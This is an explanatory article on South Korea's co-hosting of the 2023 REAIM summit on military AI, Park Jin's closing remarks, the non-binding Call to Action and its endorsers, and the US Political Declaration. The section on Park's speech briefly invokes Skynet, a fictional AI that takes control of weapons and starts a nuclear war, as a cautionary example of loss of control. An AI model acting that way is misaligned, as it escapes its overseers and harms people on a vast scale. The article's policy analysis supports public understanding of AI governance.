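# Park Jin and South Korea's co-hosting of the 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague

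## How South Korea came to co-host the summit

The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) at the World Forum in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 people attended from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. In his closing remarks on the second day, South Korea's foreign minister, Park Jin, asked other governments to support the Call to Action, the summit's non-binding statement, and announced that South Korea would host a second summit (Park, 2023, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*).

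Park belonged to the government of President Yoon Suk Yeol, which took office in May 2022, and he was holding talks as foreign minister that same month. He had left the post by September 2024. Cho Tae-yul attended the opening of the second summit as foreign minister, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024) from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

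### Military AI and the stalled talks on autonomous weapons

Military AI covers far more than weapons. According to the Dutch government's *About REAIM 2023*, armed forces increasingly use it for data analysis and decision-making. The Dutch defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, also looked forward to simpler and more efficient logistics, according to the government's news item on the summit's outcome, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). At the opening, the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, described a missile hitting a block of flats and an AI system estimating the damage and showing where survivors may be within a fraction of a second, the Greek local newspaper Parianos Typos reported. Hoekstra added that AI might even intercept the missile, but could also cause destruction within seconds.

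Diplomats discussing military AI had spent most of their time on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents call the lethal kind lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The talks took place in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The group's work led in 2019 to 11 guiding principles, which were not legally binding. Several states and organisations wanted a ban, but the group made little progress towards one.

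Part of the trouble was that the CCW expert group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision, and a government that is developing such weapons has a reason to do so. By early 2023 this had raised the question of whether the talks should move to a forum that does not require consensus, such as the UN General Assembly, as *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* noted in the online law and security journal Just Security.

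A summit avoids the rule in another way. The hosts choose the guests and propose a non-binding text, which any government can decline to endorse without stopping the others.

Some governments already had their own rules. The United States published ethical principles for all military uses of AI in February 2020, and NATO's then 30 members agreed on principles of responsible use in 2021, but most countries had no part in either.

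### From the Dutch plan to the joint statement

The summit began as a Dutch project. Hoekstra announced it at the UN General Assembly in New York on 21 September 2022. *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (Government of the Netherlands, 2022) already gives the name, dates and venue, and lists the Dutch Ministry of Defence as the only partner. Hoekstra wanted an agenda that would in time lead to international agreements on military AI, and warned that without agreements now "we will regret it later". The programme for the same day included an online talk show at UN headquarters with Hoekstra and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament.

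Dutch ministers told their parliament in a letter of 15 November 2022 (Tweede Kamer, *Algemene Vergadering der Verenigde Naties*) that representatives of 15 other countries attended the launch. They did not name the countries, so it is unclear whether South Korea attended. According to Just Security, after the New York launch the Dutch government consulted other states region by region and held exchanges with industry, then held a workshop with experts from several disciplines to prepare the substance of the summit.

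Park and Hoekstra met in Seoul on 28 September, a week after the launch. The official accounts of the meeting give no sign that Hoekstra asked South Korea to join. *2022년도 업무 추진 성과* (2022), the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' review of the year's work, lists the meeting among those at which South Korea sought support for the "Audacious Initiative", Yoon's offer of political, economic and military measures in return for North Korean denuclearisation. It also lists the meeting under relations with the Netherlands, where the substantive topics are semiconductors and nuclear power. In November, Yoon and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, recalled the meeting as a discussion of security and defence cooperation. That description could include military AI, but none of these accounts mentions it.

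A Korean vice foreign minister also met the national security adviser from the Dutch prime minister's office on 30 September, and officials of the two countries held a joint economic committee on 18 October. It is unclear who first suggested co-hosting the summit, or at which meeting.

Dutch diplomats meanwhile continued to present the summit as a national project. On 25 October Robert in den Bosch (2022), in *Seventy-Seventh Session of the UN General Assembly First Committee in New York*, told the assembly's disarmament committee that the Netherlands would host a meeting to agree on a common international agenda for military AI, within existing international law, and did not mention a partner. The Dutch ministers also called the summit a Dutch initiative in their letter of 15 November, but that passage described events in September, so its omission of South Korea proves little.

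South Korea gained a formal role two days after the letter, when Rutte made an official visit to Seoul on 17 November 2022. He and Yoon raised relations between their countries to a "strategic partnership". Paragraph 5 of their joint statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Gezamenlijke verklaring over de totstandkoming van een strategisch partnerschap* (2022), covers cyber policy and AI. In it, the two leaders agree to work together on the responsible development and use of AI and to "co-host the Summit on Responsible AI in the Military domain (REAIM)" in the Netherlands the following February.

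The summit was a small part of a broad agreement. The same statement covers North Korean missiles, hydrogen, working holidays and South Korea's bid for the 2030 World Expo, and the press report Daum's *South Korea, Netherlands agree to expand chip cooperation* (2022) led with chips, nuclear power and renewable energy. Economic ties help explain this emphasis. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Netherlands was the largest investor in South Korea of any EU member, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML was planning a 240-billion-won semiconductor cluster in Hwaseong, South Korea. But Yoon and Rutte also described their countries as middle powers with open, high-tech economies, and a summit on military AI fit that description well.

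Hoekstra announced the summit eight weeks before the November accord, and Yoon and Rutte then added South Korea as a second host. Later accounts reverse this order. Kang (2023) wrote in the *Korea Times* article *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* that the summit was one of the measures to implement the accord. The two governments described it the same way that December in the *Joint statement between the Government of the Republic of Korea* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023).

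### What each host contributed

The Netherlands proposed the summit, launched it at the UN, held the consultations and expert workshop, and provided the venue. Its foreign and defence ministries organised the event. In its news item on the outcome, the Dutch government called Hoekstra and Ollongren the hosts and South Korea the co-host. Park also acknowledged the Dutch lead, thanking the Netherlands for its "exceptional leadership" in organising the summit.

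According to the same Dutch government news item, South Korea, like the Netherlands, had been encouraging other countries to take an active part in the discussion, and this helped to bring participants and government representatives from all over the world. This is the only specific claim about South Korea's role. It is credible, because a second host can invite guests through its own embassies and contacts, but it is also the sort of thing one host says politely about another. The Dutch government did not say which countries South Korea approached, how many came as a result, or whether South Korea shared the cost or helped to write the Call to Action. On this evidence, South Korea mostly gave diplomatic support to a plan that the Dutch had already drawn up.

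South Korea was a plausible partner all the same. In June 2022, three months before Hoekstra's announcement, its foreign ministry had held the second World Emerging Security Forum, a conference on threats from disease, cyberattacks and new technology. The ministry also added two staff that year for new-technology and health security. The two countries had already hosted successive Nuclear Security Summits, South Korea in 2012 and the Netherlands in 2014. The South Korean foreign ministry's *Netherlands* shows that the Dutch foreign minister attended the 2012 summit.

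Geography probably also mattered. NATO members had already agreed on principles for using AI in 2021, so an Asian co-host from outside the alliance gave the Dutch a better claim to be holding a global discussion. But South Korea added little political diversity, since it is an American ally and Yoon had just joined Rutte in condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Two days in The Hague

The programme ran on two tracks. Different institutions organised about 25 panels over the two days, which the public could attend. Diplomats call this format "track 1.5" because officials and outsiders take part together. There were also workshops, interviews, talk shows, an academic forum, a student hub and a "Responsible Innovation Hub" where companies showed their products. Park spoke of more than 40 sessions on the first day alone, presumably counting these smaller events too.

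Speakers most often discussed how soldiers and machines work together and how much control humans should keep. According to Just Security, these discussions had moved on from definitions and abstract ethics to the practical question of how to build such control into a system. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Amnesty International presented their positions on autonomous weapons. The panels also covered subjects that had previously received less attention, including drone swarms, nuclear risks and ways to reduce harm to civilians.

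On the second day, eighty states held a closed roundtable, and many of them sent ministers. China and the United States attended. The organisers had not invited Russia, and Parianos Typos gave the invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Leaving Russia out made agreement easier, since Russia could have blocked a decision on its own in the CCW expert group. It also excluded a permanent member of the UN Security Council that was at war at the time from the discussion.

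Attendees came from a wider range of countries than the people on stage. Just Security judged from the nationalities of the session organisers and prominent figures that Western states and their partners were largely driving the issue.

On the first day of the summit, the Dutch ambassador to South Korea, Joanne Doornewaard, hosted journalists, business leaders and cyber security experts at the embassy in Seoul to watch the opening by livestream. She told them the summit was a good example of how smaller and medium-sized countries like the two hosts can start an international discussion about the challenges of the future, Kang reported. The summit's record partly supports her view. The United States had written its own principles three years earlier, yet it chose the summit in The Hague to present its Political Declaration on military AI, and neither the American principles nor NATO's had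 brought 80 governments together. However, the initiative was more Dutch than joint, and Doornewaard herself said that this cooperation had gone "somewhat under the radar".

On 17 February, the day after his closing remarks, Park also joined a roundtable on economic security, supply chains and the Indo-Pacific at a Dutch think tank, according to the Clingendael Institute's *South Korea and the Netherlands* (2023).

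## What Park Jin argued in his closing remarks

Park's speech at the closing ceremony runs to a little over 600 words in the foreign ministry's text and is the only known record of his views on military AI. He argued that AI is dangerous and changes quickly, and that controlling its military use poses two difficulties that past efforts at control did not. He concluded that governments need to give it political attention now, and said South Korea would help by bringing them together.

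### Skynet and "wrong uses"

After thanking the Dutch hosts, Park said that AI made him think of *The Terminator*. He described it as a film about stopping "a dangerous AI system called Skynet", and as a cautionary tale about AI's dangers and unintended consequences. The comparison suits a summit on military AI because, in the story, the American military puts Skynet in charge of its weapons and Skynet starts a nuclear war.

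A few sentences later Park said his aim was "to prevent wrong uses of AI in the military domain". That is a different problem from Skynet, which does something its makers never chose. In a wrong use, a person makes the bad choice, for example a commander who orders a strike from a target list that nobody has checked. Discipline, law and limits on who gets the technology help against wrong uses. Guarding against a system like Skynet calls for testing, limits on what the system may do alone, and a reliable way to switch it off.

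An army that gives the power to fire to an AI system it does not understand is misusing AI, and it loses control as a result. Park did not connect misuse and loss of control in this way, but this is probably the best reading of his speech. He also did not say which decisions an army should never hand over to AI.

### Acting "before it is too late"

Park argued that because AI is evolving rapidly, governments must "prepare and act before it is too late". He did not say what would make it too late, but there is a good case for acting early. An army can drop a planned system fairly easily. Once it has bought the system, trained its soldiers on it and seen a rival buy something similar, giving it up is much harder, and each side waits for the other to go first.

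Rapid change also makes rules hard to write, since a rule that fits this year's systems may not fit next year's. South Korea itself later argued, in its 2025 written views to the UN, that a fast-changing technology needs flexible governance. It called legally binding instruments "premature" until states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is.

Park's urgency and this later caution are compatible if acting early means holding talks and agreeing on voluntary principles, and leaving any law for later. That is roughly what he asked for, since the Call to Action is non-binding. But it somewhat weakens his "too late" warning, because a government that really thought time was running out would presumably want more than talks and a voluntary text.

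### The North Korean threat

Park said early action was "all the more important" for South Korea because of North Korea's growing nuclear and missile programme. The threat is real, but he did not explain how it relates to AI, and it could support opposite conclusions. A country next to a nuclear-armed enemy has strong reasons both to fear a machine's mistake and to want machines that find and destroy missiles faster than people can.

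South Korea's armed forces had already drawn the second conclusion. Suon Choi of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses describes their plans in *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026), citing a September 2022 article in the military's own newspaper, published five months before Park's speech. AI would support each part of the "three-axis" system against North Korea. In the first axis, the Kill Chain, which is meant to strike North Korean missiles before launch, AI would identify and track targets and shorten the time needed to decide on a strike. In the second, missile defence, it would predict flight paths and assign interceptors. In the third, massive retaliation after an attack, it would manage target lists and assess damage.

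Choi also warns that North Korea's leaders may use their nuclear weapons early if they believe that AI lets the South find and destroy those weapons, and that they have little time to react. An imperfect system could misread events. Networked weapons add another risk, because South Korea or the United States might mistake a limited attack on one hub for an attempt to paralyse the whole command system. But Choi thinks that accurate AI monitoring of the border could encourage restraint by reducing false alarms.

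South Korea has moved quickly to adopt military AI since 2023. AI analyses surveillance footage at front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division, and the military wants an AI-assisted command system for joint operations with American forces by 2029, according to Choi. The 2026 budget for AI in command and control, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving was 142.7 billion won, four times the previous year's. The arms maker Hanwha is developing a weapon that uses AI in flight to detect targets and launch suicide drones against them, with a target date of 2029.

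In October 2026 the defence ministry opened the first of five AI research hubs (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). The first hub trains robots for dangerous jobs such as clearing mines. Others will work on command and control with classified data, on AI agents, and on automated target recognition for the air force. The hubs are partly a response to North Korea, but South Korea also has fewer and fewer young men to conscript, and the ministry wants machines to do some of their work.

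Spending has grown as well. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, told parliament in November 2026 that AI, robots and drones would help turn the military into a "smart, elite force", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. A month later, the 2027 defence budget stood at 72.6 trillion won, up 7.3 percent, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026), though most of that is unrelated to AI. North Korea said that it had used AI in a new torpedo system and a hypersonic missile.

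Officials now use the kind of urgency Park expressed to argue for speed. In July 2026, Kwak Ki-ho, head of the state's defence AI research institute, said that adopting AI in defence was no longer a choice but a matter of survival (quoted in 정, 2026, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*).

Park's words could mean that the threat from North Korea makes restraint urgent, that South Korea needs shared rules before it arms itself with AI, or that he feared what Pyongyang would do with the technology. The example explains why South Korea cares about military AI, but it gives other governments no guidance, and a voluntary statement does not bind North Korea.

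### Software that inspectors cannot see

Park argued that military AI is difficult to control because, unlike what governments have tried to control before, it "is primarily about invisible software, not visible hardware".

Suppose a drone has a camera and a small warhead. On Monday its software marks vehicles on a screen, and a soldier picks the one to hit. That night engineers install an update, and on Tuesday the software picks the vehicle itself. An inspector who photographed, weighed and measured the drone on both days would find no difference. Missiles are easier to inspect because an inspector can count them and their launchers, and can estimate their range from their size and test flights.

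Even access to the code might not be enough, because the inspector would have to know that the same code will run in wartime. Few armies would let a rival read it anyway. The Republic of Korea raised a further difficulty in 2025 that Park did not mention. AI systems can be a "black box", so that even the people who use them struggle to see why they produce a particular result.

Park's contrast is a little too sharp. Arms control has dealt with hidden weapons before. Photographs can't show how many warheads a long-range missile carries, so the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors check. Military AI also needs hardware, including advanced chips and data centres, and governments can restrict its sale.

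Park's argument applies to the Call to Action as much as to a treaty, though he did not take it that far. If nobody can inspect a drone's software to check whether it chooses its own targets, nobody can check whether a state is keeping a voluntary promise about such drones. A voluntary text may hold up better despite this problem, because a state risks less by supporting a text it can drop, but that freedom also makes the text less reassuring to the state's rivals.

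### Resistance from latecomers

Restricting hardware leads to the second obstacle, which Park described as a tension between those who already have AI and those who do not. He said AI is closely tied to daily life and the economy, so people will naturally have reservations about any control that "prevents latecomers from developing their own AI technology". The same chips can run a targeting system or a hospital's software. A poor country could reasonably suspect that a rule against military AI will keep it poor, or that the leading powers wrote the rule to protect their lead. Nuclear controls have drawn a similar complaint for decades, because the main treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it denies to the rest.

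South Korea's government still accepts the premise. In the Republic of Korea's *Concept note for the Security Council high-level open debate* (2025), its UN mission called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", meaning it has both civilian and military uses. China has put the latecomers' complaint into a UN resolution on peaceful uses of technology, which the General Assembly passed for the fourth time in December 2026. According to 万 and 曹 (2026), in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the resolution reflected developing countries' legitimate demands, called for an end to undue restrictions and attacked the abuse of export controls. China is hardly a latecomer in AI and has its own reasons to oppose export controls, but the resolution passed by a wide margin, so many other governments evidently share the worry.

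Events in military AI itself give less support to Park's prediction. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a South Korean and Dutch resolution that set up three days of informal talks on the subject. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the United States and Russia were opposed, according to Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026). The Americans had said during the negotiations that they did not want the UN to govern AI. The United States did not attend the talks in Geneva in June 2026, and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

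This does not quite refute Park, because the resolution restricted nobody's technology and so gave latecomers little to resist. But he named only latecomers as a source of resistance, and his speech does not explain why two of the strongest military powers turned out to object even to a discussion.

### A political matter

Park said South Korea was ready to lead as "a leading Asian nation in AI development". He added that this fitted the Yoon government's priority of a "digital order that promotes freedom, solidarity, and human rights". Yoon had called for such an order in New York in September 2022, and his government published a Digital Bill of Rights a year later. That project mostly concerned civilian life, including fair access to technology and online safety. Park did not explain what freedom or human rights would require of military AI.

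He then cited two earlier conferences as experience to build on. The 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul brought leaders together to keep nuclear material from terrorists, and states made voluntary pledges there, such as giving up stocks of highly enriched uranium. The United States had started the series in 2010, so when Park said that the three countries organised it "together", he meant that they took turns as host. The Conference on Cyberspace, which Seoul hosted in 2013, dealt with cybercrime and internet security and access. It was also part of a series with changing hosts, and The Hague hosted the next one in 2015.

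The nuclear precedent and the cyberspace conference are both sensible models for the format of REAIM, with a non-binding text and a new host each time. The nuclear precedent fits badly with Park's point about software, though. A state can show that it has given up uranium by shipping it abroad for others to weigh, but it has no comparable way to show that it has kept humans in charge of a drone. The cyberspace conference is closer in subject but less encouraging, since governments still disagree about how to police conduct online.

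Park also promised that South Korea would discuss AI and global security later in 2023 at its yearly World Emerging Security Forum. "More importantly", he said, it would host the second REAIM summit in cooperation with the Netherlands. The ministry's text gives no date for the summit, although Kang reported at the time that it would take place the following year.

Park closed by calling the responsible use of AI by armed forces "not just a technical matter, but a political one". This is the soundest claim in the speech, and a foreign minister was right to make it to a hall full of experts. Engineers can measure how often a system mistakes a bus for a tank, but governments have to decide how many such mistakes an army may accept and who answers for them.

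Yet Park used "political" mainly to mean that the subject deserves ministers' attention. He argued that military AI needs control, but he did not say what to control or name the political choices involved. He never mentioned autonomous weapons, the laws of war or human control, although human control was among the topics that speakers had discussed most over the two days. "Human rights" appears only in the phrase about Yoon's digital order. He proposed no specific rule, but closing remarks rarely contain draft rules. He did ask governments to support the Call to Action, which covers human responsibility and international law, and he welcomed the American effort to write a political declaration.

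Attention from foreign ministers also has limits. In Small Wars Journal, Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, argued that countries cannot credibly say how they will use military AI unless the defence officials who run it take part in the discussions. In South Korea, for example, diplomats promote responsible use while the defence ministry shortens the time for strike decisions.

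### What later Korean officials kept

Cho Tae-yul, Park's successor, was much more specific when he opened the second summit in Seoul on 9 September 2024, and he covered most of what Park had left out. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he said that AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or threaten human civilisation. He wanted legal reviews to check that systems comply with international law, and ways to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions "without appropriate human oversight". He also noted that states had agreed on the Geneva Conventions, then 75 years old, only after the world wars.

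Cho also distinguished between the two dangers that Park had treated as one. His opening remarks called for safeguards against misuse. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* the next day, Cho (2024) listed escalation, failures caused by bias, and "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent", the problem that Skynet illustrates. He weighed these against benefits such as greater precision and less harm to civilians, whereas Park had mentioned AI's "opportunities" once without naming any.

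The Republic of Korea went further in that direction in its 2025 submission to the UN. It put the opportunities first, saying that AI could help soldiers tell civilians from combatants, monitor ceasefires and check compliance with arms control agreements. The risks it listed included bias, excessive trust in machines and help for malicious groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It insisted on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but warned that "overly risk-centric" discussion could stifle innovation. It again left out autonomous weapons, this time because the UN had asked for views on other uses of military AI.

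The change of government in 2025 made little difference to this policy, even though Lee came from the party that had opposed Yoon. Chairing a Security Council debate that September, Lee compared AI to a tiger cub that could grow up to devour people, borrowing the image from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate* gives the full text. Lee warned of an AI arms race and, echoing Park's worry about latecomers, of a "silicon curtain" between countries with the technology and countries without it. Like Park, he also confused loss of control with deliberate misuse. He said misinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks will follow if AI "loses control", but people do all of those things on purpose.

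Park cited North Korea's weapons as a reason to govern military AI, but Cho's two speeches, the 2025 submission and Lee's address do not. Leaving them out may have been tactful, since it is harder to get 160 other countries to support a text about one country's enemy. The later texts also omit Park's contrast between software and hardware, which was his best argument.

South Korea continued to favour talks and gradual steps. When introducing the 2025 resolution, Kim (2025) said in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5* that AI's effects on peace and security needed "urgent attention", and offered informal exchanges as part of a "step-by-step process". Klare reported that at those exchanges in June 2026, the South Korean ambassador Song Si-Jin proposed that states spend the coming months considering what the General Assembly might do next. Nguyen (2026) reported in *UN to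 use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that by the end of October the assembly's disarmament committee had approved a third resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands, with 171 states in favour, and that the resolution provided for a "structured dialogue".

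## What the Call to Action says and who endorsed it

The REAIM Call to Action, which Park asked governments to support, is four pages long. It has a short preamble, sixteen numbered paragraphs setting out the endorsers' shared views of military AI, and nine more inviting states, companies and researchers to act. Governments, industry, research institutes and international organisations could all support it.

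The Call to Action comes closest to defining responsible use in its preamble, which states that armed forces should use AI "in full accordance with international legal obligations" and without undermining international security, stability and accountability. The first requirement adds no new obligation, since states already have to obey international law. The second is open to dispute, because two rival governments could each say that their own AI-guided missiles make the region more stable.

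### What the endorsers recognise

In paragraph 3, the frankest, the endorsers admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the effects of AI across the armed forces. An army can test whether its software recognises a tank in snow, but it has no good way to test how that software will behave against unfamiliar enemy software or how a nervous enemy commander will respond.

The endorsers conclude that everyone needs to learn more, though one could instead conclude that armies should hold back from uses they do not understand. Paragraph 4 calls for better knowledge, including "myth busting", and paragraph 7 for an assessment of the risks of each type of use. This is sensible for software that orders spare parts, because an army can correct the mistakes, but it is a weaker answer for weapons, where the first serious mistake may kill people.

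Paragraph 8 suggests why the endorsers did not go further. Armed forces that adopt AI too late may be at a military disadvantage, and those that adopt it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause "inadvertent harm". Both are true, but the paragraph doesn't explain how to tell which danger is greater in a given case. If a navy's new missile defence system has passed half its trials when a rival deploys a similar one, an admiral who wants to deploy it now can cite the first danger, and an engineer who wants to finish the trials can cite the second. The admiral will probably win, since a government worries more about its own military weakness than about harm to foreigners. The only remedy in the paragraph is for states to share lessons about reducing risk.

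The firmest promise is in paragraph 6, where the endorsers say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". They promise only to try, and the promise covers who answers for a decision rather than who makes it. An army could arguably satisfy paragraph 6 by letting a drone choose its own targets and court-martialing the officer who launched it if it hit an ambulance, even though no human had approved the strike.

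Paragraph 12 comes closer to requiring control. It covers safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Courthouse News read that phrase as a caveat and compared it with a remark at the summit by Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, that the human always has to make the decision but "there are exceptions".

The phrase could also be a warning. If software proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 36 seconds for each. On a strict reading, the army should slow the software down or add officers until someone can check each target properly, while a looser reading lets it accept 36-second checks because people cannot do better. The wording supports both, though paragraph 13 gives some support to the stricter reading because it calls for training so that soldiers understand a system's limits, including biases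 in its data, and do not rely on it too much.

In paragraph 15, the endorsers want exchanges between states so that all of them, "especially developing countries", can benefit from military AI and deal with its risks. Paragraph 18 adds training and joint work to build states' abilities. Neither paragraph contains a promise of money, equipment or looser export controls, and the endorsers accept in paragraph 23 that national security and commercial secrecy will limit what companies share.

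### What a state has to do under paragraph 19

Seven of the Call to Action's first sixteen paragraphs begin with "We recognise", and four of the last nine begin with "We invite". Governments that endorse this wording agree that the problems exist but leave the response to those they invite to act.

In paragraph 19, the endorsers "invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles" on responsible military AI. A defence ministry would comply by writing down how its forces may use AI, for example who approves a new system, what tests it must pass and who is responsible for its errors. The United States had published its principles three years earlier, so it had largely complied before it endorsed the text.

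The paragraph sets no deadline or minimum content, and nothing in the text requires publication. A state that has written nothing by 2030 can therefore say that its officials are still working on a framework, and decline to show a draft. A single page promising to use AI responsibly would also count. Strictly speaking, the state endorsed an invitation and has issued it, so nobody could show that it had failed. If the paragraph had required each endorser to publish its rules for approving AI systems by the end of 2024, anyone could have checked in January 2025.

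The other paragraphs have the same gaps. The text sets no deadlines, requires no reporting and does not define AI. It does not mention nuclear weapons or autonomous weapons, which diplomats had by then discussed for almost a decade. It mentions civilians once, in paragraph 2, as people AI might protect.

In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government described the Call to Action modestly, as a first step and a basis for talks on international frameworks. It said that a broad group of countries had committed itself to a process meant to ensure responsible use. This description is fair, since the endorsers commit themselves in paragraph 17 to "continuing the global dialogue". Outsiders can check whether the endorsers keep this promise, at least as a group, by seeing whether further meetings take place.

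### Park's concerns in the text

Several of Park's themes appear in the Call to Action. The preamble covers unintended consequences, and paragraph 1 covers the speed at which armed forces are adopting AI. Park said that AI is closely tied to ordinary life and the economy, and in paragraph 17 the endorsers similarly note that most development takes place in the civilian world. Paragraph 15 partly addresses his worry about latecomers. Park also promised dialogue among governments, the private sector, civil society and academia, the same four groups named in paragraph 9. This language is standard at such meetings, so the overlap is not evidence that South Korea drafted the passage.

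The Call to Action does not include Park's stated aim of preventing "wrong uses" of military AI. The dangers it describes are accidental: unreliable systems, unintended escalation and inadvertent harm. It does not address deliberate misuse by governments or armed groups, and it does not mention North Korea or human rights.

The Call to Action also does not address Park's point about invisible software, although a paragraph on how states might reassure one another about their software would have been useful.

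Park wanted governments to act on the dangers of AI "before it is too late". The Call to Action mentions lateness only in paragraph 8, where the danger is that a military adopts AI too late.

### Who endorsed it

The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including Palestine, a non-member observer state at the UN. The list's web address is dated 16 February 2023, the summit's second day. Just Security gave the same figure in March, and so did *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published in October for the American Society of International Law.

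The higher figure comes from Hoekstra (2023), who said in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* that more than 60 countries had already endorsed the text. Sterling (2023) gave the same number for Reuters in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, while Courthouse News counted 60 and added that 20 other countries had attended without signing. Hoekstra may have included governments that had promised support and never confirmed it, or he may have rounded up. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives "more than 50", which fits the list, and Horowitz and Kahn give "about sixty" in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The best figure is 57, because it is the only one supported by a list of named countries.

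The United States, China, Britain and France endorsed the Call to Action, leaving Russia as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not. China endorsed it despite its differences with Washington. Its representative, Jian Tan, told the summit that countries should oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and should work through the UN, according to Sterling. Some later reports leave China out. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* conflates the first two summits and describes about 60 countries, "excluding China", as backing a single document. That description is true only of the second summit's text.

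The endorsers include 27 of NATO's 30 members at the time, along with close American partners such as Japan, Australia and South Korea. Relatively few developing countries endorsed the Call to Action, although it has a paragraph about them. The list includes only four African countries (Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe) and three from Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador).

Israel took part in the summit but did not endorse the Call to Action, Sterling reported. India, Brazil and South Africa also attended without endorsing it, according to Just Security. Austria is not on the list of endorsers either. Ukraine did not attend.

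Courthouse News reported at the time that the reasons were unclear. Austria, Brazil and South Africa wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and Just Security suggested that such states might see the new initiative as a risk to that goal. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chile had pressed for binding rules alongside Brazil and still endorsed the Call to Action. Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine endorsed it in February and in May joined 11 other governments in proposing a treaty protocol on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists that protocol among the proposals to the CCW expert group.

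Austria did not object to voluntary texts as such either. Within 13 months it had agreed to help chair working groups under the American declaration, and it later endorsed the document from the third REAIM summit, according to the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). India and Israel probably had other reasons. Bruun and colleagues report that both had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in the 2025 CCW talks, so even loose language about human oversight may have deterred them.

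### The Global Commission

The endorsers did not agree to establish a global commission on AI, and the Call to Action does not mention one. Some press reports say that they did, including *Military experts meet to explore AI use in armed forces missions* in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

The commission was a Dutch plan. In his closing speech, Hoekstra invited the audience to think about the structure of a Global Commission "that we aim to launch", and Dutch ministers later told parliament only that it had been announced during the summit. The mistaken idea that the summit agreed on the commission probably began with the Dutch government's news item on the outcome, which described the planned commission and then quoted Hoekstra as "delighted that we've been able to reach agreement on this". A hurried reader would take "this" to mean the commission. Bruun and colleagues also write that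 the summit gave the commission its task, but Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* traces its two-year mandate to the Dutch government, which fits Hoekstra's words better.

One of the commission's jobs was to clarify how to define AI in the military domain, according to the Dutch news item. The 57 endorsers had therefore agreed on the responsible use of military AI before they had defined it.

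### The US Political Declaration

Park also welcomed a second non-binding text, the Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, which US Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins presented at the summit. Just Security noted that neither document refers to the other and that the American one was more specific and ambitious, with twelve guidelines for how armed forces should behave.

American officials then revised the Declaration. The version that states began to endorse that November has ten measures, which *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the Declaration. The Call to Action mentions "appropriate safeguards" in general terms, whereas the Declaration includes several concrete ones. Under the Declaration, senior officials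 should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons. Armed forces should test systems throughout their working lives, check that software that keeps learning still has its safety features, and be able to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

The endorsing states also undertake to carry out these measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. If a state published nothing, others could see that it had fallen short, which is not the case under paragraph 19 of the Call to Action. But each government decides how much information is appropriate. Steene and Jenks add that the measure on auditing concerns a state's own defence staff and gives outsiders no right to inspect.

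Das (2023), in *Modern Warfare*, reported that the February version covered the safety of nuclear weapons, and Sterling quoted its call for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons. The November revision removed both. It calls for trained users who can make informed judgments and for a responsible human chain of command.

No state had publicly endorsed the Declaration when the October note went to press. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsers on 1 November. By the middle of the month there were 45, including South Korea but not China, according to Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. There were 54 in March 2024, when the State Department held the first full meeting. Three working groups were planned there, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs, according to Akin Gump's *State Department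 Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

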